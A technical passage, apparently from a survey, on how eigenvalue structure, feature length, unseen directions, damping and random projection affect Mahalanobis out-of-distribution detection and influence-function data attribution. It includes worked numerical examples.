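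A high AUROC does not require large scores, because small excesses across 503 directions add up to a reliable signal. If the components were independent and Gaussian, an AUROC of 94 per cent would require only about 15 per cent more variance per direction, which would raise typical self-influence by the same percentage. Real features are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the actual excess could be much larger. Still, the detection results mainly show that the house numbers departed from the training data along minor components, not that their scores were inflated by factors of a hundred or a thousand. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence for their own network, where self-influence was inflated for test points far from the training data.

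### Minor components matter in some networks but not others

Several recent detectors start from Kamoi and Kobayashi's pattern. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes that out-of-distribution inputs deviate mostly outside the main subspace of the training features. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) relies on an earlier finding that such inputs typically have more of their squared length outside that subspace. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) creates outliers by moving training features along the components with the least variance. These outliers are unlikely under the training distribution, but natural out-of-distribution inputs may not look like them.

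Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested the pattern on many large pretrained image models, using ImageNet for the familiar inputs and five other datasets for the unusual ones. They recomputed the false-positive rate using only the K directions with the most variance, then only the K with the least. For a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, most of the detection power came from low-variance directions, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. Some other models reached nearly their best rate with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

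Janiak and colleagues also compared how much each direction contributes, on average, to the scores of unusual and familiar inputs. One model had larger gaps between these averages in many directions than a sibling model fine-tuned on different data, yet it detected unusual inputs no better. One group's average score can be much higher without separating the two groups if scores vary widely within each group, which is the reverse of the Gaussian calculation above.

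Across models, detection was better when the steepness of the within-class eigenvalue spectrum multiplied by the local dimension of the data (the number of directions the data occupy locally) was low. Among models with the same local dimension, those with steeper spectra therefore tended to detect unusual inputs less well. Very small eigenvalues magnify the components of familiar inputs as well as unusual ones, and some familiar inputs have unusually large components in those directions.

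The layers that best reveal an out-of-distribution input also depend on the kind of input. In another experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and computed a weighted combination of Mahalanobis distances from several layers. Lee's method detected indoor and outdoor scenes with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent when the weights were fitted on such scenes, but only 43.4 per cent when they were fitted on house numbers. With a single mean for all classes, the AUROC fell less, from 98.4 to 76.7 per cent.

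### Direction and length

An unusual direction is not enough to inflate a score if the feature vector is short. Janiak and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let p_k be the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the eigenvector e_k. Applied to self-influence without damping, their factorization is

φᵀ C⁻¹ φ = ‖φ‖² · Σ p_k / μ_k

The first factor depends only on length, and the second only on direction. (In their own formula the vector is the deviation from a mean, so "length" there is the distance from that mean.)

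In the earlier two-feature example, C = diag(1, 0.0001) and the average training self-influence is 2. An input of length 1 with 1 per cent of its squared length along the second axis has a self-influence of 0.99 + 0.01/0.0001, or about 101. Self-influence is proportional to the square of the length, so shrinking the vector to a tenth of its length lowers its self-influence to 1.01, below the training average, although its direction is just as unusual. Its influence scores fall tenfold because they are proportional to length.

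Networks do produce shorter features for unusual inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs in increasing amounts. At each layer, it measured the length of the features after multiplication by the layer's weight matrix, and the share of the features' squared length that lay in the main subspace of that matrix. As the rotation or noise increased, the share in the subspace fell, and the length also fell in the later layers.

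Kang and colleagues argue that unusual inputs produce shorter feature vectors because much of their activation lies outside the directions that training features occupy. The weights mostly act on those directions, so each layer passes on little of the activation that lies elsewhere. The vector shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms determine most of the output. In their experiments on eight datasets, predictions drifted towards the constant output that minimises the training loss, though adversarial inputs were among the exceptions.

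If this account is right, an unusual direction in one layer turns into a short vector in the next. The choice of layer for φ then matters a great deal, because the same input could have a large, inflated self-influence when φ comes from a middle layer and a small one when it comes from the last layer. Gradient features mix the two effects. The gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input activations and a signal passed back from the output. Its length is the product of their lengths, so it can be short if either of them is short.

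Some networks do the opposite. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reconciles Kang's finding with the older view that networks extrapolate wildly. Regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers tend to continue their last linear piece, so their predictions diverge as the input moves away from the training data. Normalization layers bound the activations, and a softmax bounds the output. When predictions diverge, features can grow in proportion to the distance, and a tenfold increase in their length multiplies self-influence by 100 even if their direction is ordinary.

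Müller and Hein (2025) show in *Mahalanobis++* that the length of feature vectors can seriously impair out-of-distribution detection. They focused on a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Its Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2 per cent of the images in NINCO as in-distribution, although NINCO's creators had checked that it contained no ImageNet classes. Images with short feature vectors scored as familiar and images with long ones scored as unusual, whether or not they came from ImageNet. Artificially lengthening the features of the out-of-distribution images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

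The most striking failures were on the simplest images. An earlier benchmark includes 17 tests with synthetic images, such as noise and black or single-colour pictures. Images with little variation produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. A test counts as failed if the false-positive rate is 10 per cent or more. The Mahalanobis detector failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 on a SwinV2 model and 14 on a transformer trained with CLIP, which matches images to captions.

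To fix this, Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. All three models then passed all 17 tests, and the SwinV2's false-positive rate on NINCO dropped from 58.2 to 31.3 per cent. Across 44 ImageNet models and five collections of unusual images, the average rate fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. For one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, it fell from 95.5 per cent, about chance, to 44.5 per cent. Three models got slightly worse, two of them trained with a recipe that already produces feature vectors of fairly similar length.

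Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that most of the information for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is in the direction of their features. Their score is the cosine of the angle between an input's features and the nearest class mean. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was 96.4 and 89.1 per cent, against 89.2 and 82.7 for Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, they report Mahalanobis AUROCs of about 42 per cent for two collections of scenes, so the scenes tended to score as more familiar than the ImageNet test images. The cosine doesn't give extra weight to small-eigenvalue directions, so its success is evidence that direction matters in general, but not that small-eigenvalue directions matter in particular.

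Feature length sometimes helps to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power β between −2 and 2, where β = 1 gives unit vectors and negative values exaggerate differences in length. The best β varied widely across models and out-of-distribution datasets, and was sometimes negative. On the 12 models in their main comparison, replacing raw features with unit vectors lowered the average false-positive rate only from 37.2 to 36.0 per cent.

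Short feature vectors are also a bigger problem for attribution than for these detectors. If the last layer has no bias, an all-zero feature vector has zero self-influence, but its Mahalanobis distance from any nonzero class mean is positive. A detector can ignore the length of the feature vector, but an influence score depends on it because the predicted change in the output is proportional to the length of the test gradient. A low influence score for a black image may correctly estimate how little its output depends on the parameters, but it doesn't indicate that the image is unusual.

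### When a strange input gets familiar features

No choice of weighting helps if the network gives an out-of-distribution input the same features as a familiar one. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "feature collapse" for this mapping of distinct inputs to identical features. Neural collapse is a related but different phenomenon that concerns training examples of the same class. If φ(test) equals φ(z) for some training example z, then the test input has the same influence scores and self-influence as z.

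Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain Feature Collapse* why this happens to networks trained on narrow data. If every training image is medical, knowing that an image is medical doesn't help predict its class. A network that keeps only what it needs for classification will discard this information, and then it can't tell when an image is not medical. Yang and colleagues prove that the features contain no information about the domain if domain cues are independent of class cues and training compresses the features as far as possible. Real training compresses the features less, so they extend the argument to partial loss of information.

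Yang and colleagues found that detectors for networks trained on medical images accepted 53 per cent of handwritten digits as familiar. Even with ImageNet pretraining, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on single-domain datasets had a false-positive rate of 38.9 per cent on images from other domains. The rate fell to 0.9 per cent when they used unchanged features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on varied images, and measured the distance to neighbouring training images.

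These results concern features near the end of the network. Two images with identical last-layer activations can have different first-layer gradients, because those gradients depend directly on the pixel values. A score that uses gradients from every layer could therefore distinguish two images that a last-layer score cannot, unless the signal passed back to the first layer is close to zero.

### New classes that resemble the old ones

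An out-of-distribution input can also have ordinary features simply because it looks like the training data. Müller and Hein's tests include SSB-hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble those of ImageNet, and iNaturalist photographs of plants that ImageNet does not cover. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's false-positive rates, in per cent, with raw features and with features rescaled to length 1.

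| Model | SSB-hard, raw | SSB-hard, rescaled | iNaturalist, raw | iNaturalist, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| SwinV2 | 81.4 | 62.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

On raw features, the SwinV2 detector misses 3.5 per cent of the iNaturalist images and 81.4 per cent of the SSB-hard images, with the same covariance matrix and threshold. Rescaling the features lowers both rates, but the detector still misses 62 per cent of the SSB-hard images, so short feature vectors explain only part of the problem.

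General-purpose features can make this worse. The unchanged DINOv2 features missed only 0.9 per cent of images from other domains but 79.7 per cent of images from new classes within the training domain. The gap was smaller for the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which missed 38.9 per cent and 61.8 per cent respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that features trained on a single domain cannot detect both kinds of image, and they use pretrained features to check the domain, then the classifier's own features to look for new classes.

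## What happens in directions the training data never used?

Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a unit may stay at zero for every training image and then switch on for an unusual new one. The training features do not vary along that unit's axis, so the eigenvalue there is exactly zero.

Without damping, influence scores grow as an eigenvalue approaches zero but drop to zero when it reaches zero, so for these scores a zero eigenvalue can't be treated as the limit of a small one. Li and colleagues treat it that way when they divide by the smallest eigenvalue to estimate an unusual input's self-influence. Their estimate is right with damping, because the smallest eigenvalue is then λ.

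### Range and kernel

The kernel of C is the set of vectors v for which Cv = 0. Its range is the set of vectors that C can produce, and because C is symmetric, the range consists of everything at right angles to the kernel. Every training feature vector lies in the range. To see why, take any v in the kernel and write

vᵀCv = (1/n) Σ (φ(zᵢ)ᵀv)² = 0

Squares cannot cancel, so φ(zᵢ)ᵀv is zero for every training example.

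A test input's feature vector, unlike a training input's, can lie partly outside the range. Hu and colleagues split it into two perpendicular parts, φ(test) = φ_in + φ_out, with φ_in in the range and φ_out in the kernel. Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue but doesn't change the eigenvectors, so Q⁻¹φ(train) is still in the range and its inner product with φ_out is zero. The influence score therefore depends on the test input only through φ_in, for any λ.

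Without damping, C has no inverse, and the usual substitute is the pseudoinverse C⁺, which replaces each positive μ_k with 1/μ_k and leaves the zeros at zero. Influence scores ignore φ_out under this convention too, but the choice makes a large difference to self-influence:

- With damping, it is φ_inᵀQ⁻¹φ_in + ‖φ_out‖²/λ.
- With the pseudoinverse, it is φ_inᵀC⁺φ_in.

As λ shrinks towards zero, influence scores approach their pseudoinverse values, while self-influence grows without limit if φ_out is not zero. Software that computes a pseudoinverse treats eigenvalues below some cutoff as zero, since rounding errors may turn a true zero into something like 10⁻¹². If the cutoff is too low, the self-influence of an unseen direction jumps from zero to a very large number.

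### A third axis for the four points

If we add a third feature that is always zero to the earlier example, the training set becomes (1, 0.01, 0), (1, −0.01, 0), (−1, 0.01, 0) and (−1, −0.01, 0), and C = diag(1, 0.0001, 0). The table compares an input along the small-eigenvalue axis with one along the unseen axis.

| Test input | λ | Self-influence | Scores with the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
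| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0001 | 5,000 | ±50 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 99 | ±0.99 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |

The average self-influence of the training examples is about 1.5 at the lower damping and 1.0 at the higher, so both test inputs look extreme. Yet (0, 0, 1) has no influential training examples. Its self-influence is 1/λ, so increasing the damping a hundredfold divides it by 100, even though the network and the data are unchanged. At λ = 0.01, the two inputs have similar self-influence.

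Most real inputs would have components both in directions the training data used and in directions it didn't. The input (1, 0, 1) has exactly the same influence scores as (1, 0, 0), about 1 in size, but at λ = 0.01 its self-influence is 101 instead of 1. An input can therefore have an ordinary and quite stable list of influential examples even when its self-influence is a hundred times the training average, because the list reflects only the part of the input that resembles the training data.

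Varying λ separates the two cases. As λ approaches zero, λ times the self-influence tends to ‖φ_out‖², the squared length of the unseen part. For (0, 0, 1), this product is 1 at every λ. For (0, 1, 0), it is 0.99 at λ = 0.01 but 0.0099 at λ = 0.000001.

An unseen direction can make attribution scores unstable only if some input's gradient has a component along it. When the output comes from softmax probabilities, no input, even one far out of distribution, has a gradient component along the redundant weight directions described earlier, so the zero eigenvalues for those directions never cause this instability.

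### Why a score of zero can be right

In a linear regression whose third feature is zero on every training example, gradient descent never moves the third parameter from its starting value, and deleting a training example doesn't change that. The prediction for (0, 0, 1) is that starting value, so no training example contributed to it.

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, give a more general version. They replace a network with its linear approximation around some starting parameters and train it with a convex loss and a penalty on distance from those parameters. If the training gradients are linearly independent, retraining on any nonempty subset of the data moves the parameters only by a combination of training gradients. The change in a test output is then a weighted sum of inner products between the test gradient and the training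 gradients. If these inner products are all zero, deleting even most of the training set leaves the output unchanged.

Real networks are not linear in their parameters, and their gradients change during training. Early steps may move the parameters in directions that the final gradients no longer span. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) analyses unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of reweighting an example through every training step. Under the paper's assumptions, the result converges to the pseudoinverse influence function plus a component in the kernel of the Hessian. This component may depend on the whole course of training, but it is zero for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression.

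In a regression experiment on concrete strength, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that only a tiny part of the test gradients lay in the kernel, so the extra component barely affected the predicted changes. But they did not choose the inputs to be unusual. For an input with a large φ_out, retraining might change the model's prediction in ways that the influence function misses.

Self-influence measures how far the output would move if the test input itself joined the training set with a small weight. The other examples limit the change in directions that the training data use, but nothing limits it in unseen directions, where the parameters keep moving for as long as training continues. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have to assume that the reweighted example has no gradient component in those unseen directions, because the response would otherwise diverge.

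Stopping after a finite number of steps keeps the response finite. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the factor that replaces 1/μ_k for K steps at learning rate η is

(1 − exp(−ηKμ_k)) / μ_k

This tends to ηK as μ_k goes to zero. With 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, ηK is 100, the same as 1/λ for λ = 0.01. Doubling the number of steps would double the self-influence of (0, 0, 1), so self-influence partly measures how long training lasted.

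A score of zero can be unstable. At λ = 0.0001, moving the first training example by 0.001 along the third axis and recomputing C raises its score with (0, 0, 1) from 0 to about 6. Li and colleagues were concerned that small changes in the data could alter which examples appear influential, and that concern applies here even though the scores start at zero.

### How random projection mixes the two parts

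The exact zero depends on keeping φ_out at right angles to the training features, and random projection doesn't do this. Even so, *GraSS* (2025) describes it as one of the simplest ways to speed up influence functions and still among the most accurate. As in TRAK, let P be a random matrix with one row per parameter and only m columns. Hu and colleagues call the projection a sketch, and m is the sketch size. If φ now stands for the full gradient before projection, the sketched score is

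(Pᵀφ(test))ᵀ (PᵀCP + λI)⁻¹ (Pᵀφ(train))

Let r be the rank of C, the number of its positive eigenvalues. If m is no larger than r, the projected covariance normally has no zero eigenvalues. The training features then use every direction in the projected space, so the projection of φ_out lies entirely in directions they use.

Suppose a projection from three dimensions to two keeps the first two axes and sends the third to (0.7, 0.7). (A random projection would mix all three axes, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The training examples become the original four points, so the scores between them don't change. The test input (0, 0, 1) becomes (0.7, 0.7). Without damping, its scores with the four training examples are about 71, −69, 69 and −71, and its self-influence is 4,900. The pseudoinverse in three dimensions gives zero for all of these. Hu and colleagues call this effect leakage.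 With λ = 0.01, the largest leaked score is only 1.4, and the self-influence is 49, compared with 100 before projection.

The earlier identity, that mean squared influence equals self-influence, holds in the projected space without damping as long as the projected covariance is invertible. An input with extreme self-influence must then have large scores with some training examples, even if the exact scores are all zero, so an undamped sketch can't be used to identify inputs that have no influential training examples.

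Repeating the calculation with another random projection can reveal the leakage. If the entries of P are independent Gaussian numbers, P's effect on φ_out is independent of its effect on the training features, and the leaked scores are as likely to be positive as negative. They therefore tend to cancel when averaged over many projections. The part of the score that comes from φ_in does not.

### What the error bounds guarantee

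Hu and colleagues first consider test inputs with no unseen part. Without damping, sketching preserves all their scores exactly if P sends no nonzero vector in the range of C to zero, which requires m ≥ r. If P does send such a vector to zero, that vector's sketched self-influence is zero even though the exact value is positive, so the relative error cannot be bounded. In large networks r is usually close to n, so the sketch needs about as many dimensions as there are training examples.

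Damping lowers this requirement. A sketch size of order d_λ/ε², where d_λ is the effective dimension, is enough to keep the error, with high probability, below

ε √(φ(train)ᵀC⁺φ(train)) √(φ(test)ᵀC⁺φ(test))

They also show that for some matrices a Gaussian sketch cannot do with a smaller order of magnitude.

The two square roots contain undamped self-influences, so the bound is loosest for inputs whose self-influence is inflated. For (0, 1, 0) and any of the four training examples, the product of the square roots is about 141. With ε = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 14, although the exact score at λ = 0.01 has a magnitude of only 0.99. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

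For the unseen part, the leaked score is at most

- ε ‖φ(train)‖ ‖φ_out‖ / μ_min without damping, where μ_min is the smallest positive eigenvalue of C
- ε ‖φ(train)‖ ‖φ_out‖ (1/λ + 2μ_max/λ²) with damping, where μ_max is the largest

Both bounds are proportional to the length of φ_out, so an input with a short gradient leaks little. They are also proportional to 1/√m, so halving them requires a sketch four times as large.

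The damped bound can be looser than the undamped one. For the four points, the factor multiplying the lengths is 10,000 without damping and 20,100 at λ = 0.01, and damping tightens the bound only when λ is above about 0.014. Yet in the worked projection, damping of 0.01 reduced the largest leaked score about fiftyfold, so the bound is evidently too loose to help choose λ.

The leakage bounds also require a sketch size of order r/ε², even with damping, because the proof controls P over the whole range of C. With 5,000 training examples, r could be as large as 5,000, so ε = 0.1 could require 500,000 dimensions times an unspecified constant. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, TRAK defaults to 512 dimensions, or 2,048 for a language model, with no damping. These sketches are far too small for the guarantee to apply to unusual inputs.

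A variant called LoGra saves more computation by projecting a layer's input activations and its backpropagated signals separately. Hu and colleagues prove similar leakage bounds for it. But each projection has to be accurate, and the total sketch size is the product of the two projection sizes, so it grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error. Halving the error therefore requires a sketch 16 times as large, rather than four times as large.

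### How large a sketch needs to be in practice

Hu and colleagues compared sketched scores with exact scores on 500 test examples for each of the three models, trained on digits or photographs, whose eigenvalues they had plotted. They repeated each measurement with five random projections and divided every error by the two square roots in the bound above.

Hu and colleagues plotted the 95th percentile of this relative error against m/d_λ. Once the sketch size was comparable to the effective dimension, the error began to fall roughly as the theory predicts. Because these errors include any leakage, they conclude that leakage also decreases quickly as the sketch grows. This suggests that sketches much smaller than the rank of C can work for ordinary test inputs.

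The evidence is weaker for unusual inputs. The test examples were held out from the same data sets as the training examples, and the experiment did not measure leakage separately. A 95th percentile does not show how bad the worst 5 per cent of scores are, and a few strange inputs would probably fall in that group. The undamped self-influence in the denominator does not include φ_out, so an input with a long φ_out and a short φ_in could have a very large relative error. An experiment on typical digits and photographs would be unlikely to include such an input.

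Hu and colleagues recommend first using a large sketch to find the damping that gives the best LDS on a small validation set, then setting the sketch size to a multiple of the effective dimension at that damping. In their experiments, a multiple between 10 and 100 was enough. If the effective dimension were 100, the sketch would need between 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions.

Without enough damping, increasing the projection dimension can make attribution worse. Park and colleagues noticed that TRAK's LDS sometimes falls as the projection dimension rises, but could not explain why. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* traces this to insufficient damping. TRAK did poorly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but with well-chosen damping the larger projections eventually gave better LDS. The paper's explanation is that a projected matrix with more dimensions is closer to singular.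 Once the projection dimension exceeds the number of training examples, the projected covariance must again have zero eigenvalues.

### When the matrix does not match the training features

So far, C has been an average over the same training examples that receive scores. Developers sometimes estimate it from a random subset instead to save computation. A training example outside the subset can then have a component in the kernel of the estimated matrix, and its score includes the product of this component and the test input's component, divided by λ.

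Suppose 10,000 training examples consist of one rare example at (0, 0, 1) and copies of the four points. The third eigenvalue is 0.0001, so the undamped score between the rare example and a test input at (0, 0, 1) is 10,000. A random subset of 1,000 examples has a 90 per cent chance of missing the rare one. If the subset misses it, the estimated eigenvalue is zero and the score depends on the inversion method. The pseudoinverse gives a score of 0, so the only influential example appears to have no influence. Damping of 0.000001 gives a score of 1,000,000, although the correct score at that damping is about 9,900.

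K-FAC causes a different problem because it can assign positive eigenvalues to directions along which no training gradient has a component. It combines two covariance matrices, one for input activations and one for backpropagated signals, and therefore also covers combinations of one example's activations with another's signal. If both matrices are computed from the full training set, every training gradient still lies in the range of the combined matrix.

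Leakage can occur without any random projection, as in this example of a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first training example has activations (1, 0) and signal (1, 0), and the second has activations (1, 1) and signal (1, 1). A test input has activations (1, −1) and signal (0, 1). The inner product of two gradients is the inner product of their activations times the inner product of their signals. The test gradient is therefore orthogonal to both training gradients, because its signal is orthogonal to the first example's signal and its activations are orthogonal to the second example's activations. Both influence scores are zero with the exact C, but K-FAC without damping gives −8 and −4.

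EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors. Some of these eigenvectors may still combine seen and unseen directions, so the correction may not bring the scores back to zero. Hu and colleagues leave the effect of projection on EK-FAC as an open problem.

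## Does damping solve the problem?

Damping prevents scores from growing without limit as an eigenvalue shrinks, because every eigenvalue of Q is at least λ. It is less effective at making them stable, and it suppresses directions that may carry information about how the model depends on its data. How much this matters depends on λ and how long training lasted.

### A limit on the size of scores

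Suppose a test input has a component of 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. Training components along that eigenvector are typically about √μ in size, so a typical influence score from this direction is

√μ / (μ + λ)

Without damping, the typical score is 1/√μ, which grows without limit as μ approaches zero. With damping, the score rises as μ falls towards λ, peaks at 1/(2√λ) when μ = λ, and then drops towards zero as μ falls further.

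| Eigenvalue μ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.10 |

The row for 0.0001 corresponds to the input (0, 1) in the four-point example. This input's scores of 100 fall to 50 at λ = 0.0001 and to 0.99 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.01 they are exactly as large as the scores of (1, 0), because an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than λ gives the same typical score as one 100 times larger than λ.

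Damping lowers the peak in the scores and moves it from the smallest eigenvalues to those near λ. The root-mean-square score over the training set is at most ‖φ(test)‖/(2√λ). For example, when λ = 0.01 and ‖φ(test)‖ = 1, it can be as high as 5.

A single score can exceed this limit by a factor of up to √n if only one example has a component in the direction. If that component is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the example's score with (0, 1) is 10,000 without damping, 5,000 at λ = 0.0001 and 99 at λ = 0.01. Such a large score can be correct, as it was for the children in the hospital data. In a linear regression on those data, four children among about 20,000 patients would give the child indicator a mean square of 0.0002. If the indicator were uncorrelated with the other features, damping of 0.01 would divide its contribution by about 50.

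### Small scores can still change sign

Damping divides every score from a given direction by the same number, so it cannot make those scores steadier relative to their size. At λ = 0.01, moving the training example from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) with C fixed still changes its score with (0, 1) from 0.99 to −0.99.

Damping does stabilize the score of an input with a substantial component along a well-covered direction. Without damping, the same shift changes the score of (1, 1) from 101 to −99. At λ = 0.1, the score falls only from 1.01 to 0.81, because nearly all of it now comes from the first axis.

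Damping works much better against errors in the matrix. Underestimating the second eigenvalue by half doubles the undamped score of (0, 1), but raises the damped score by only half a per cent at λ = 0.01.

But damping makes the scores sensitive to λ. Where μ is far below λ, a score is nearly proportional to 1/λ, much as self-influence is in an unseen direction. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the score of (0, 1) from 9.1 to 0.99 but lowers the score of (1, 0) by less than 1 per cent. The analyst's choice of λ therefore largely determines the size of the score for the inputs that prompted the damping.

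### Do the suppressed directions matter?

Wang and colleagues tested how much worse attribution gets without the low-curvature directions, those with small eigenvalues. They trained fully connected networks on 6,144 images of either handwritten digits or clothing, and set λ to 0.0001. Finding the exact eigenvectors would have taken too much computation, so they used the ones from EK-FAC. They restricted the scores to directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, then lowered the cutoff by factors of ten to 0.00001, computing LDS at each cutoff.

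Restricting the scores to high-curvature directions lowered LDS substantially. LDS also kept rising after the iterative solver for the inverse had converged in those directions and was still improving in the others. The suppressed directions evidently contain information about retraining, at least for ordinary images like these.

The experiment does not show that less damping is always better. Wang and colleagues chose a small λ so that the low-curvature directions would have a visible effect. In their main experiments on the same two data sets, they used a λ of 0.0052, which is 52 times larger. At that value, damping removes about 98 per cent of the contribution from a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

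Hu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that low-curvature directions can be dropped safely. As explained earlier, this is because errors in an eigenvalue far below λ barely change the damped inverse. They note the contrast with Wang and colleagues and attribute it to the different targets used. Hu and colleagues compare a projected score with the damped formula, while LDS compares scores with retrained models.

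The four-point example shows how both can be right. The training examples (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) have an undamped influence score of 1 − 1 = 0, and in linear regression, deleting one leaves the prediction for the other unchanged. At λ = 0.01, the score is 0.98. Dropping the second direction changes it to 0.99, an error of 1 per cent relative to the damped formula. But both scores are wrong, since neither example influences the other. Damping had already removed almost all of the second term, which is needed to cancel the first.

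Even the claim about the damped formula needs care when the input is unusual. Dropping the second direction reduces the score of (0, 1) from 0.99 to zero. Hu and colleagues measure error relative to the product of the square roots of the two undamped self-influences, which is about 141 here. By that measure, losing the entire score is an error of 0.7 per cent.

### Damping that nobody chose

Software can also add damping without the user's knowledge. The iterative method that Koh and Liang used to avoid forming the inverse sums a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + r + r² + …. With step size α, the sum of the first J terms replaces 1/(μ + λ) in each direction by

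[1 − (1 − α(μ + λ))ᴶ] / (μ + λ)

Where the eigenvalue is large, the power vanishes and the result is correct. Where μ + λ is tiny, the expression is close to αJ, however small the eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues approximate the whole expression by 1/(μ + λ + 1/(αJ)), so stopping after J terms is like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. For small steps, the approximation is at most about a quarter too low.

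This hidden damping can exceed the intended amount. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* lists this solver's default settings as λ = 0.001, a scaling factor of 5 (which makes α = 0.2) and 1,000 iterations. With these settings, the hidden damping is 1/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005, five times the stated λ.

When the matrix is ill-conditioned, the solver needs many iterations to reduce the hidden damping. The series converges reliably only if α is below 1/(μ_max + λ), where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If μ_max is 100, α must be below 0.01, and reducing the hidden damping to 0.001 takes more than 100,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each step so that the low-curvature directions converge almost as fast as the others. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

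Differences in damping can also be mistaken for differences between algorithms. Koh and Liang reported that their iterative solver gave more accurate results than a standard alternative, conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues found that the solver itself had no advantage. The results differed because the software had applied different damping strengths to the two methods.

### A model tied to its trained parameters

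So far, damping has looked like a distortion of the correct answer. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can also be read as the correct answer to a different question. Suppose that, after reweighting example z by ε, training starts from the trained parameters θ̂ and minimises

R(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

The last term penalises distance from θ̂. If the loss is quadratic and z's gradient has a component g along an eigenvector, the best parameters move by −εg/(μ + λ) in that direction, which is exactly the damped formula. A damped score therefore estimates how the output would change if the model had to stay near its current parameters. The penalty matters most where the loss is flat, because nothing else keeps the parameters near θ̂ there.

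Damping penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference from retraining without this penalty the proximity gap. For a fully connected network trained on a tenth of the MNIST dataset, raising the damping strength λ widened this gap. It also made the linear approximation more accurate, because the parameters moved less, and the solver more accurate, because the matrix was better conditioned.

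They also compared influence scores with actual changes in test loss after removing single examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the scores had a correlation of 0.98 with a version of tethered retraining that also discourages changes to the model's other predictions, but −0.55 with retraining from scratch. Single deletions are a harder test than LDS, though, because randomness in training can have a much larger effect than removing one example.

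In some models, the damped formula describes real training better than the undamped one does. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 on the four-point data, the factor given earlier for unrolled differentiation, (1 − exp(−ηKμ))/μ, makes the score of (0, 1) with (1, 0.01) about 0.995. The damped formula with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.01 gives 0.990, and the undamped formula gives 100. The undamped score describes a fully converged model, and this one would need about three million steps to get 95 per cent of the way there along the second axis. Damping therefore removes no real influence in this case.

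Wang and colleagues use this relationship to set λ without tuning. They divide training into three segments, compute 1/(ηK) for each from its average learning rate and number of steps, and average the results. For the clothing images, 20 passes through the data gave λ = 0.0052. A variant that trained the same network for three passes at a third of the learning rate gave 0.10. Fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text gave 0.011.

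A λ well above 1/(ηK) suppresses effects that retraining would produce, while a λ well below it adds effects that training was too short to produce. This assumes that curvature stays roughly constant within each segment, which is only approximately true for a neural network.

### The tether without an inverse

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pull toward the trained parameters without inverting a matrix. It adds noise to gradient descent so that the parameters vary around their trained values, and records the losses on training and test examples along the way. A training example is influential if its loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on a test example, and the score is minus the covariance of the two losses.

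In flat directions the parameters could wander indefinitely, so Kreer and colleagues sample from a distribution proportional to

exp(−Σ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2)‖w − θ̂‖²)

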